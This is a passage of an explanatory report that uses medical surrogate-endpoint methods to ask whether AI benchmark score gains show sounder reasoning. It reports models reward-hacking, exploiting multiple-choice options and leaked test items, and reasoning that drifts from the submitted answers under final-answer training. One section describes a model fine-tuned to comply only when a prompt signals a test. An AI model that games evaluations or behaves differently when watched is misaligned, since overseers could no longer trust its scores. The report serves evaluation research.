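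The method can work even if no treatment has a significant effect, so a collection of changes to an AI model could include many that achieved little, as long as their effects varied enough to reveal a pattern.

### How strong the relationship must be

Agencies that decide which treatments to pay for give this kind of evidence the most weight. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025) describes a widely accepted ranking with this evidence at the top, followed by correlations among patients and then biological plausibility.

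The best-known cut-offs come from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefit of treatments. IQWiG's *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) requires the lower confidence limit of the correlation between effects to be at least 0.85. The surrogate supports no conclusion if the upper limit is below 0.7, according to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* (2019), a breast cancer study. These limits correspond to R-squared values of about 0.72 and 0.49.

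The exact numbers are conventions. A 2017 review, also called *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, describes IQWiG's values as arbitrary, and *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (2020) accepted surrogates with an R-squared of 0.6 or more. It's also hard to say what an R-squared of 0.8 means for a particular drug. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, report a further objection from the statistician Mitchell Gail and colleagues. Enrolling more patients in a new trial makes a direct measurement of the true endpoint more precise, but a prediction from the surrogate stays uncertain however many patients enrol, unless R-squared is exactly 1.

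*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a more practical measure of the same name, the smallest effect on the surrogate needed to predict a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. The 2% gain in bone density that the SABRE researchers estimated is a threshold of this kind. IQWiG allows the use of this measure when the correlation falls between the two cut-offs.

*Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (2026) reports an analysis of 11 trials in advanced prostate cancer. R-squared was 0.61 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.87), so the surrogate's validity was unclear. A new drug would have to cut the rate of progression or death by at least 15% (a hazard ratio of 0.85 or lower) before anyone could predict that it would prolong survival.

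### Why Prentice's criterion does not settle the question

Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, applies this approach to changes in AI products. He proves that Prentice's criterion can hold without trial-level surrogacy, and vice versa.

His proof uses an invented set of product changes. Each raises the surrogate by one or two units, and within each comparison the outcome depends only on the surrogate, so the criterion holds. But the strength and direction of that dependence vary between changes so that the outcome rises or falls by one unit at random. Knowing how far the surrogate rose therefore gives no information about whether the outcome improved.

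The direction can't vary like this for soundness, because a soundly solved item is also a correct one. If the share of correct answers that are sound stays constant, soundness must rise whenever the score does. But the size of the gain in soundness can be unpredictable. Suppose one developer's model gains 10 points, and 80% of its correct answers are sound both before and after the change. Another model gains 20 points, with a constant share of 40%. Prentice's criterion holds in both comparisons, yet soundness rises by 8 points in each, even though the second score gain is twice the first.

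Retraining raised the model's score from 60% to 80% and its soundness from 20% to 40%. The criterion fails here because the sound share of correct answers changed, from a third to a half. But if every change to the model raised score and soundness by equal amounts, trial-level surrogacy would still be perfect, since the gain in score would exactly predict the gain in soundness.

Whether score gains help in choosing between training methods depends on how score and soundness vary together across many changes in training. The different hacking rates of GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 therefore do not show that score gains are useless for this purpose.

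### Noise makes a relationship look weaker

Researchers can only estimate each effect, and errors in the estimates hide part of the relationship. Schultzberg illustrates this with invented figures for a customer-support agent. The surrogate is the agent's score on test tickets, and the outcome is the share of real customers whose problem stays resolved for a week.

Suppose the true effects on the score vary between changes with a variance of 4, and measurement error adds a variance of 1. Then 4/5, or 0.8, of the observed variance is real. The effects on customers are much smaller and harder to measure, so only half of their observed variance is real. If the true R-squared is 0.6, the expected result from a large set of changes is

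$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

By IQWiG's standards, a moderate relationship would look like a poor one. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the error variances and subtracting them before calculating R-squared. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 changes, as much noise as signal and a true R-squared of 0.5, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average. The correction removed nearly all of this bias, but the corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

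The correction assumes that the errors in the two effects are unrelated. When Schultzberg gave the errors a correlation of 0.3, a true R-squared of 0.60 came out as 0.86, and with a correlation of 0.5, as 0.98. This is a serious risk for studies of reasoning if researchers calculate the score and the soundness rate from the same solutions, because a lucky run on a few items raises both.

### Release, reject or test

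Schultzberg turns the relationship into a rule for whether a company should release a new change based on its score, reject it, or run an A/B test (a randomised comparison with real users). Under the rule, the company releases a change only if the estimated chance that it has no benefit or does harm is at most 10%. It rejects a change only if the estimated chance of a benefit is at most 10%.

In the customer-support example, a change that raises the score by $x$ points has a predicted effect on customers of

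$$0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5) \text{ points}$$

with a standard deviation of 0.22 points around the prediction. At $x = 2.94$ the predicted benefit is about 0.28 points, which leaves a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative. The company therefore releases changes that gain at least 2.94 points, rejects those that lose more than 3.02, and tests the rest. The release threshold is Schultzberg's version of the surrogate threshold effect. It depends heavily on the true R-squared:

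| True R-squared | Gain needed for release | Released | Rejected | Still need a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 57% |

Even when score gains predict gains in soundness with an R-squared of 0.9, which a health agency would consider strong, most changes still need a direct test of soundness because most are small.

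Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested its headlines on readers. He used 183 experiments that each compared two headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After correction for noise, R-squared was 0.023. The release threshold was a gain of 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so every headline had to be tested.

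The result was weak because clarity and clicks are different things, which is partly why Schultzberg chose the example. Measurement error does not explain it, since both effects were estimated fairly precisely. The example shows that applying the rule prevents reliance on a poor surrogate. But the changes were to headlines, not to an AI model, and the endpoint was user behaviour, so the result is no evidence about whether benchmark gains reflect better reasoning.

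A rule that works at first can also stop working unnoticed. Once a company releases high-scoring changes without testing them, it no longer learns what those changes do. Schultzberg simulated a point after which very large score gains came from changes that harmed users. The share of released changes that brought no benefit or did harm rose to 31%, above the promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs, while testing a random 40% of the released changes detected it in 96%. A laboratory that chose training methods by score would similarly have to keep checking soundness in a random sample of the methods it adopted.

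### Pooling unlike changes

Pooling different kinds of change can create a correlation between score gains and outcome gains that doesn't exist within any one kind. Schultzberg gives an example with two classes of change, which we can think of as prompt edits and new models. Prompt edits lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and new models raise both by 3. Within each class, the two effects each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so R-squared is zero.

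In the pooled data, the gap between the classes adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9:

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{9^2}{(1+9)(1+9)} = 0.81$$

The score can distinguish a new model from a prompt edit, which the developer already knows, but it can't help choose between two prompt edits. An analyst who saw only the pooled data would wrongly think the score an excellent surrogate. In a simulation with less extreme classes, the values for the separate classes were 0.72 and 0.02, and the pooled value was 0.27, which describes neither class. When Schultzberg applied the pooled rule to the weaker class with a 5% limit on bad releases, the actual rate of bad releases was 10.6%.

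He calls comparisons across whole models the extreme case of this mistake. The main results of Ren and colleagues show why. Across all eleven models, the score and the adjusted score correlate at 0.99, mainly because the scores range so widely, from 10% for GPT-4.1 to 48% for GPT-5.5. Among the four strongest models, whose scores are within three points of each other, the correlation falls to about 0.45. Four models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but developers usually have to choose between options whose scores are about that close.

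For the same reason, evidence about one training method may not transfer to another. Suppose a laboratory trains models on worked solutions that experts have checked, and finds across a hundred runs that score gains go with gains in soundness. It then starts rewarding models for correct final answers. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a proof, so a given score gain could come with a much smaller gain in soundness. The earlier runs can't show how much smaller, just as trials of other osteoporosis drugs couldn't show what fluoride does to bone. Buyse and colleagues say that applying a surrogate to a new treatment takes a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology. For AI, it would have to rest on an understanding of what each training method rewards.

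Defining the classes in advance helps only if the developer knows which differences matter. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, one change in five belonged to a different class without the developer knowing. The estimated R-squared for the whole mixture was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, but 26% of the released changes had no benefit or did harm, rather than at most 10%.

### Model versions as small trials

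The closest existing data on reasoning come from successive versions of the same model. Ren and colleagues gave ten versions from three families the same 289 problems, and one judge from outside each family assessed that family's solutions. Each upgrade from one version to the next can count as the treatment in a small trial.

| Upgrade | Share of solutions hacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 49.5% to 39.1% | Rose |
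| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 39.1% to 37.0% | Rose |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 to 3 | 20.7% to 14.9% | Rose |
| Gemini Pro 3 to 3.1 | 14.9% to 13.4% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 50.3% to 43.2% | Direction not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 43.2% to 20.4% | Direction not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 20.4% to 35.2% | Fell |

In the five upgrades for which Ren and colleagues state the direction of both changes, accuracy and hacking moved in opposite directions. In the last upgrade, accuracy fell and hacking rose. If scores were rising only because models took more shortcuts, we would expect accuracy and hacking to rise together.

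But seven upgrades are weak evidence. If the directions were independent coin tosses, five out of five would agree about one time in 16, and these upgrades are not independent. Neighbouring upgrades share a model, so an underestimate of hacking by Claude Opus 4.7 would exaggerate both the fall before it and the rise after it. Two of the changes in hacking, of 2.1 and 1.5 points, are smaller than the expected standard error for samples of this size. Developers also change many things between versions, so accuracy could improve and hacking could fall for separate reasons.

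The hacking rate is also the wrong measure for this purpose because it covers wrong answers as well as right ones. Models hack more often when they are stuck, and a more accurate model gets stuck less. Its hacking rate could therefore fall even if the share of its correct answers reached by sound reasoning stayed the same.

The adjusted score is a better endpoint, and Ren and colleagues report it for a few pairs of versions in their main results. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the score rose by 28.5 points and the adjusted score by 22.2. From DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro, the gains were 30.2 and 23.8 points, and from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the losses were 8.0 and 7.1. The two scores moved in the same direction in each pair, but the gains in the first two pairs were so large that this was almost certain. GPT-5.5's adjusted score could have been lower than GPT-5.2's only if the clean share of correct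 answers had dropped from 81% to below 33%.

The experiment with prompts that discourage shortcuts provides twelve more comparisons, in which only the prompt changed. Each cell gives the change in the score, then the change in the adjusted score, in percentage points.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| States how solutions will be graded | −2.7, −0.6 | −1.9, +2.0 | −0.6, 0.0 |
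| Lists forbidden shortcuts | −4.5, −2.6 | −3.1, +3.1 | −2.1, 0.0 |
| Demands proof that the answer is the only one | −5.0, −2.6 | −4.3, +1.1 | −2.4, 0.0 |
| Requires a plan and labels for guessed steps | −5.0, −1.1 | −16.2, −8.2 | −3.3, −0.6 |

The score fell in all twelve cases, while the adjusted score fell in six, stayed the same in three and rose in three. R-squared across the twelve is 0.74, but it drops to 0.22 without Claude's result under the strictest prompt. These figures are also less informative than twelve separate trials would be, because the comparisons share baselines and problems, and both scores come from the same solutions.

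### The missing dataset

A proper test needs many more changes, and someone would have to design it for the purpose. The following specification is this report's own proposal.

**The interventions** should belong to one class that developers use. A good candidate is training runs that start from the same open model and reward correct final answers, but differ in their problems, reward details and training length. The model has to be open so that researchers can examine its activations. Researchers should choose the settings at random and keep every run, including the failures. Other classes, such as prompt edits or training on worked solutions, would each need a separate collection of interventions.

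**The paired measurements** are the change in score and the change in soundness for each run, relative to the starting model. To keep the errors unrelated, researchers should split the problems at random, measure the score on one half and soundness on the other, and collect fresh solutions from the starting model for every comparison. Since soundness has no reference standard, they should measure it in more than one way:

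- expert-checked judgements of the written solutions, with the judge's accuracy estimated separately before and after training
- accuracy on altered problems where known shortcuts give wrong answers
- for a sample of runs, analysis of the activations, with predictions of failures recorded in advance

AI researchers can run two versions of a model on the same problem, several times if necessary. If they measured both correctness and soundness on a subset of problems, they could see directly whether the answers that became correct also became sound. Doctors lack this advantage because a patient in an ordinary trial receives either the drug or the placebo, so nobody sees what the other would have done. Margueritte and colleagues point out that even infinitely many randomised trials could not show how a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome are related within individual patients.

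**The number of interventions** needed depends on the standard of proof. The table shows how high the observed correlation must be for its lower 95% limit to reach IQWiG's 0.85. The values come from a common approximation and hold if the runs are independent and the effects contain no noise.

| Number of interventions | Observed correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.91 |
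| 100 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.88 |

If the true correlation were 0.95, about 27 runs would give an 80% chance of meeting the standard. At 0.90, the same chance would require about 170 runs. If the true correlation were 0.5, about 80 runs would usually be enough to place it below IQWiG's lower cut-off and so show that the score is a poor surrogate.

Noise raises these numbers, so about 200 runs per class seems a reasonable target. Schultzberg's simulations of the release rule suggest a similar number. One in five sets of 100 past changes produced a rule that exceeded its 5% limit on bad releases. That share fell to 13% for sets of 200 changes and 6% for sets of 400.

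Each run also needs enough problems. With 1,000 solutions from each model and a soundness rate near 50%, the estimated change in soundness has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Two hundred runs would then require judging 400,000 solutions, more than a hundred times as many as Ren and colleagues judged for their main results. Experts could label only a small fraction, so the study would depend on an automatic judge whose errors the experts had measured.

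Large laboratories probably have part of this dataset already, because they routinely score their training runs. They would still have to measure the soundness of those runs, and using only the runs that had looked promising could distort the result. Schultzberg describes a log that keeps only changes whose measured score effect was at least average. In that example, the usual noise correction subtracts more variation than the log contains, and a true R-squared of 0.6 is estimated as 1.

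## How a score can rise while reasoning gets worse

Even if score gains usually go with gains in soundness, a particular training run can raise a model's score while the model answers fewer questions soundly. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) called the medical version of this problem the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse, as the heart drugs in CAST did. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions statisticians had proposed.

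### A hundred items

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items. A model can often guess the answers to 60 of them, perhaps because the wording gives them away, but has to work out the other 40. A developer retrains the model, with these invented results:

| | Correct before | Sound before | Correct after | Sound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 guessable items | 30 | 10 | 48 | 10 |
| 40 other items | 20 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
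| All 100 items | 50 | 30 | 60 | 22 |

The score rises by 10 points while the number of sound solutions falls by 8. Within each version, correct answers are still positively associated with sound reasoning, because a wrong answer never counts as sound.

Since soundness is the score $s$ times the clean share $c$ of correct answers, it falls from one version to the next whenever

$$\frac{c_1}{c_0} < \frac{s_0}{s_1}$$

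where 0 marks the old version and 1 the new. In the example, the clean share was 60% before training, so a rise from 50 to 60 hides a loss once that share drops below 50%. It dropped to 37%. A smaller gain takes less to undo. If the score had risen only to 52, a drop in the clean share from 60% to 57% would have been enough.

Scoring the two groups of items separately would have revealed the problem, since the model's correct answers on the items it couldn't guess fell from 20 to 12. But the developer would have to know which items were guessable.

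### Where the paradox comes from

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three sources of the paradox. The treatment may harm the outcome directly, the surrogate and the outcome may be correlated only because something else affects both, or the treatment may change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome. The first two resemble failures in Fleming and DeMets's diagrams. MacCormick and colleagues note that someone who thinks all three sources unlikely has better grounds for trusting the surrogate, though this is a matter of judgement.

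Training could damage a model's reasoning without the damage showing in its benchmark answers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes something close to this. Training that rewarded right answers mostly restored the models' accuracy, but one variant stopped writing any reasoning partway through training. Losing the written steps would harm reasoning on problems that need them, regardless of the score on easier problems.

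Greater model size is a plausible cause of both higher scores and sounder reasoning. But that gives no reason to expect sounder reasoning from a training method that raises a model's score without making the model larger.

The 100-item example illustrates the remaining source. Training added correct answers only on the guessable items, which a model can get right without sound reasoning. It also reduced the number of correct answers on the items where every correct answer came from sound reasoning.

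### Ruling it out

Statisticians have found conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a compact set. Let $S^1$ and $Y^1$ be the surrogate and the outcome under treatment, and $S^0$ and $Y^0$ the same without it, with higher values better. The paradox cannot occur if:

1. a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome in each group: $P(Y^a > y \mid S^a = s)$ increases in $s$;
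2. the treatment does not lower the surrogate: $P(S^1 > s) \ge P(S^0 > s)$ for all $s$;
3. among people with the same surrogate value, the treated do at least as well: $P(Y^1 > y \mid S^1 = s) \ge P(Y^0 > y \mid S^0 = s)$ for all $s$.

A benchmark always meets the first condition, provided some correct answers are sound, and anyone can check the second from the scores. Everything then depends on the third condition, that the clean share of correct answers has not fallen, which cannot be checked from the scores. The conditions are also stricter than necessary. If the clean share in the example had fallen only to 55%, the third condition would have failed, but the number of sound solutions would still have risen from 30 to 33.

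*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) aims for a test that is no stricter than necessary. The test calculates the lowest treatment effect compatible with the observed data and some assumptions, and excludes the paradox if that effect is above zero. When the test fails, there is always a possible process that would produce the same data and harm patients. Similarly, a developer who knows only a new model's score can't rule out that its reasoning got worse, because unsound reasoning could have produced every correct answer.

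Investigators usually have an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new one that measured only the surrogate. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) ask how much the new study would have to differ from the earlier one for the treatment to do harm. They estimate the average outcome at each level of the surrogate in the earlier study, generate hundreds of altered versions of that relationship, and calculate the treatment effect in the new study under each. The *resilience probability* is the share of versions in which the treatment does harm, so a low value is reassuring, despite the name. The *resilience bound* is the effect that a chosen share of the versions, such as 90%, exceed. The *resilience set* contains the sizes and shapes of alteration for which the bound stays at or above zero.

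They tried this on two HIV trials that compared three-drug treatment with two-drug treatment. The surrogate was the change in CD4 count and the outcome was the change in viral load. The resilience probability was 0.014 and the bound was 0.41, which suggests little risk. But they had to choose how far the relationship might shift between trials. With a much larger allowance the bound became negative, and one earlier trial isn't enough to determine which allowance is right.

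For the 100-item benchmark, suppose the developer knows that the old model solved 30 items soundly and the new one scores 60, and expects the clean share to stay near 60%. The chance that the new model solves fewer items soundly than the old one is about 2% if the standard deviation of that estimate is 5 percentage points, and about 16% if it is 10. That chance depends almost entirely on how much a new training method might change the way the model gets its answers.

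In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a more cautious method. They judge a surrogate by its worst case over the possible relationships between a patient's results with and without treatment, and reduce its weight towards zero when the data are compatible with harm. AI researchers face less uncertainty about this relationship because they can run both versions of a model on the same items.

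### Training on the measurement

Drug companies choose compounds partly by their effects on markers, but a molecule stays the same once chosen. AI developers use scores to choose between models and, during training, to adjust the model itself thousands of times in whatever way improves the score.

Choosing by score is not enough to produce the paradox. Let $\Delta U$ be the change in sound correct answers and $\Delta V$ the change in unsound ones, so that the score changes by $\Delta U + \Delta V$. Across many training runs, the best straight-line prediction of the change in soundness has slope

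$$b = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta U) + \operatorname{Cov}(\Delta U, \Delta V)}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta U + \Delta V)}$$

If the two changes are unrelated, the slope is positive, and the highest-scoring run will on average be sounder than the others. The slope is negative only if shortcuts tend to displace sound solutions and the covariance exceeds the variance of $\Delta U$ in magnitude. With standard deviations of 1 point for sound answers and 3 for unsound ones, and a correlation of −0.5, the expected loss of soundness is 0.07 points for each extra point of score.

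Training can replace sound solutions with shortcuts. Suppose that on the guessable items a model's derivations succeed half the time and its guesses succeed 70% of the time. Rewarding correct answers will then push the model towards guessing. If it also starts guessing on the other 40 items, where guesses rarely succeed, it will miss some that it used to solve by derivation. Its overall score can still rise because most of the benchmark's items are guessable.

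### Leaked test items

If test items appear in the training data, a model can recall their answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for such recall inside models from the Qwen2.5-Math family. In the smaller model, resetting three layers cut accuracy on 38 apparently leaked items from 39.5% to 2.6%, or from 15 correct answers to one. On a benchmark without leaked items, similar changes to the main, larger model left accuracy at 70%.

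This is good evidence that some correct answers depended on memorized material that the models didn't need for new problems. It also suggests that leaks need not damage a model's ability to reason. A model that recites an answer it would otherwise have derived produces one fewer sound solution on the benchmark, but it may solve new problems as well as before. The bigger danger is that leaked items raise the score enough to hide a loss of reasoning ability caused by another part of training.

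### Exploitable answer formats

Multiple-choice questions give a model a list of possible answers, which a user's question usually lacks. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 25 language models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to produce an answer themselves.

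Guessing explains some of the gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores. If a model picks at random among four options whenever it can't work out the answer, a free-answer score of $s$ becomes $0.75s + 0.25$, so 60% becomes 70%. Models trained to reason at length still tended to score higher than this formula predicts. They sometimes worked out a wrong answer and picked the nearest option, but that accounted for only about 23% of the questions they got right with options and wrong without them.

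The gap mostly disappeared when models had to reason before seeing the options and then match their answer to one of them. In that format, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance. The three largest models without special reasoning training scored higher when they saw the options from the start than in this two-step format, even when the researchers also gave them credit for every question they had answered correctly without options.

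In another test, reasoning models worked out an answer before they were given the options, and could then reason again. Replacing one option with "No other option is correct" lowered most models' accuracy by 10 to 20 points. When this new option was the right answer, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it only 58% of the time, which suggests that it often picked the most plausible of the remaining options instead.

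Eliminating options can be sound reasoning. If one of four answers must be right and a model refutes three, it has justified the fourth. That is evidence that the model can choose among listed answers, but not that it can solve the problem without the list. The study compares question formats, not training methods, so it doesn't show that any model's reasoning got worse. It does show that a model trained on multiple-choice questions could gain many points by using the options better.

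### Recognising a test

A model could also reason soundly on benchmarks and carelessly elsewhere if the questions are recognizable as a test. A judge who reads the model's test solutions would not catch this, because the reasoning in them is sound.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses this for alignment tests, which check whether a model follows the norms its developers intended. A model's behaviour may depend on a signal correlated with being tested, as well as on the conversation itself. Two models with different dispositions can then produce identical results on a finite test, like the two program-repairing agents that Cherep and colleagues describe, but behave differently elsewhere. To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled a test. Its behaviour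 changed when the signal was implicit.

The argument also applies to reasoning, because it doesn't depend on what the test measures. It doesn't require deception either, since a model may just have learned to work methodically on questions that look like exam questions. But a constructed example shows only that the problem can occur. Santos-Grueiro gives no rates for leading models, and none of the evidence here shows that test recognition has raised any model's reasoning scores.

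### Rewards for final answers

The most direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train reasoning models. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely.

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input, in this way. They then used a judge model to check whether the written reasoning on each test item led to the model's submitted answer. In one solution, the reasoning led to −11, but the model submitted 10, which was correct. The table gives the percentage of items before and after training, with 500 items per benchmark.

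| Benchmark | Correct | Correct with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 26.2 → 28.6 | 24.8 → 22.8 |
| MathVista | 68.6 → 75.6 | 67.2 → 70.8 |
| MMMU | 55.0 → 55.8 | 52.6 → 48.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 37.4 → 40.4 | 35.2 → 36.2 |
| WeMath | 58.0 → 67.4 | 56.6 → 58.8 |
| Average | 49.0 → 53.6 | 47.3 → 47.4 |

On MathVision and MMMU, the model's score rose while fewer of its answers were both correct and consistently reasoned. On MathVision, it answered 12 more items correctly, but 10 fewer correctly with consistent reasoning. Changes of that size could be due to chance. Even the larger fall on MMMU, of 4.4 points, is only about 1.4 times its standard error if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. On average, correct answers with consistent reasoning did not fall.

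The decline in the quality of correct answers is much clearer. Across the 2,500 items, the number of correct answers that were inconsistent with the reasoning rose from 44 to 155, and the consistent share of correct answers fell from 96% to 88%. This decline breaks the third condition for excluding the paradox, but accuracy rose just enough to offset it.

The later part of training looks worse. The share of answers that were correct with consistent reasoning peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 training steps, then fell to 47.4% by step 140. Accuracy was probably about 53% at the peak and rose by perhaps a point over the remaining steps. However, picking out the peak afterwards exaggerates the fall. A second run on the same training data, reported elsewhere in the paper, ended with both measures higher than they started, at 52.9% correct and 49.9% correct with consistent reasoning.

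The answer format also mattered. On multiple-choice items, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.8%, while the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the model's reasoning fell from 49.4% to 48.8%. On items without options, both measures rose. Jia and colleagues found that on multiple-choice items the model typically reasoned to one answer and then submitted the letter of another.

The measure also has faults. The judge could not see the images, so it sometimes flagged a solution as inconsistent when the options appeared only in the picture. It also tended to flag solutions in which the model briefly corrected itself. And consistency is weaker than soundness, since bad steps can lead consistently to a right answer.

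*CLARity* (2025) reports a similar case with legal multiple-choice questions. As training on final answers continued, accuracy rose, but the reasoning agreed less and less with the chosen option, as rated by a judge model. This decline is an average across responses, so the number of questions answered both correctly and consistently could still have risen.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) helps explain how bad reasoning survives this kind of training. The researchers used a model to judge the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. Solutions to easy problems contained better reasoning than solutions to hard ones, and on problems that the model being trained never properly learned, the reasoning did not improve during training. Training rewarded flawed solutions, so it did little to discourage them.

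None of this evidence firmly establishes that a training change raised a benchmark score and lowered the soundness of the reasoning. Jia and colleagues come closest, but the declines in soundness they found were small and did not appear in one of their runs, and they measured only written reasoning.

### What happens to the written steps

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested more directly whether models use what they write. They cut off a model's reasoning after each word or word fragment and made it answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of its final answer after $k$ of these pieces, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$, the causal importance of the reasoning is

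$$CIR = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

where $JS$ measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A value near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote anything. They also measured *sufficiency*, by checking whether a second model reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did from the reasoning and the question together.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 puzzles and other tasks, with rewards based only on its answers, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On a matrix transformation task, for example, accuracy improved while the written steps shrank to a plan too vague to lead a reader to the answer.

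These results don't show that the model's computation became unsound. On the tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any written reasoning did about as well. The 3-billion-parameter network could evidently do those tasks in its activations, whether by a good method or a shortcut. But its written reasoning had become worse evidence of its computation, which makes a real loss of soundness harder to notice.

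### When the same training helps

Training on final answers can also strengthen sound methods. Yu and colleagues found that causal importance and sufficiency both rose on a geometry task. The model tended to write out concrete steps, such as finding the equations of lines and calculating where they meet, and depended more on those steps for its answer. Across the 40 tasks, both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, probably because the model could not have improved that much without using the written steps.

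The training problems matter too. Jia and colleagues trained the same image-reading model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in plain text, and tested it on the same five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%. The share of items answered correctly with consistent reasoning rose from 47.2% to 50.7%, while the share answered correctly with inconsistent reasoning fell from 1.9% to 1.2%. This may be because numerical answers are harder to guess than multiple-choice answers, although the two sets of training data differ in many other ways.

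A score can improve without the model learning to solve anything new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates three kinds of gain: solving problems that only the trained model can solve, solving problems more reliably, and finishing within the response length limit. The first kind is rare. Finishing sooner may raise the score without changing the reasoning. Greater reliability makes the reasoning sounder if, for example, the model used a sound method on three attempts out of eight before training and now uses it on seven. But training can also make the model use a shortcut more reliably.

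Much therefore depends on what the model does before training starts. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the causal importance and sufficiency of the written reasoning at the start of training correlated across tasks with their values at the end, at 0.40 and 0.62. For eight tasks on which both measures had fallen close to zero, they then tried training the model first on worked reasoning from a stronger model, with the answers left out. After 64 such examples, the usual training on final answers raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65, and accuracy ended well above the roughly 30% the model had reached without those examples.

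## Which claims a score can support, and on what evidence

Training on final answers can raise a model's score while either strengthening or weakening its reasoning. A higher score alone is therefore poor evidence that the model reasons better, but it can be good evidence for a narrower claim. Drug regulators have had to work out how narrow such claims should be, because they often decide whether to approve a drug before anyone knows what it does for patients.

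### How regulators limit a surrogate

The FDA sorts surrogate endpoints into three grades: candidate, reasonably likely and validated. A candidate is still under evaluation (AgencyIQ, *Surrogate endpoints*). A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale from biology or epidemiology but too little clinical data to validate it (AgencyIQ, *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?*). A validated surrogate has both the rationale and the data. The legal definition, in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, similarly separates markers "known to predict" clinical benefit from those "reasonably likely" to do so.

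A surrogate's grade determines which kind of approval it can support. A validated surrogate can support traditional approval, while a reasonably likely one can support only accelerated approval, which is for drugs that treat serious conditions and meet an unmet need. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the benefit does not appear. That trial matters because Lp(a) would have fitted the description of a reasonably likely surrogate quite well before Lp(a)HORIZON.

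The weak point of accelerated approval is that a drug can be approved on a surrogate measure before any trial confirms that it helps patients. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because a small trial showed a slight rise in the protein dystrophin. An advisory committee and the agency's scientific staff had recommended against it. The FDA later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and when the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reviewed these cases, nobody had completed a trial confirming that any of the drugs helped patients.

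A surrogate is validated only for a *context of use*, which specifies the measurement, the patients and the purpose. The FDA's decision on bone density, for example, does not cover men or spine scans. Once the FDA has formally qualified a biomarker for a context of use, any company can use it in that context without another review of the evidence, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program*.

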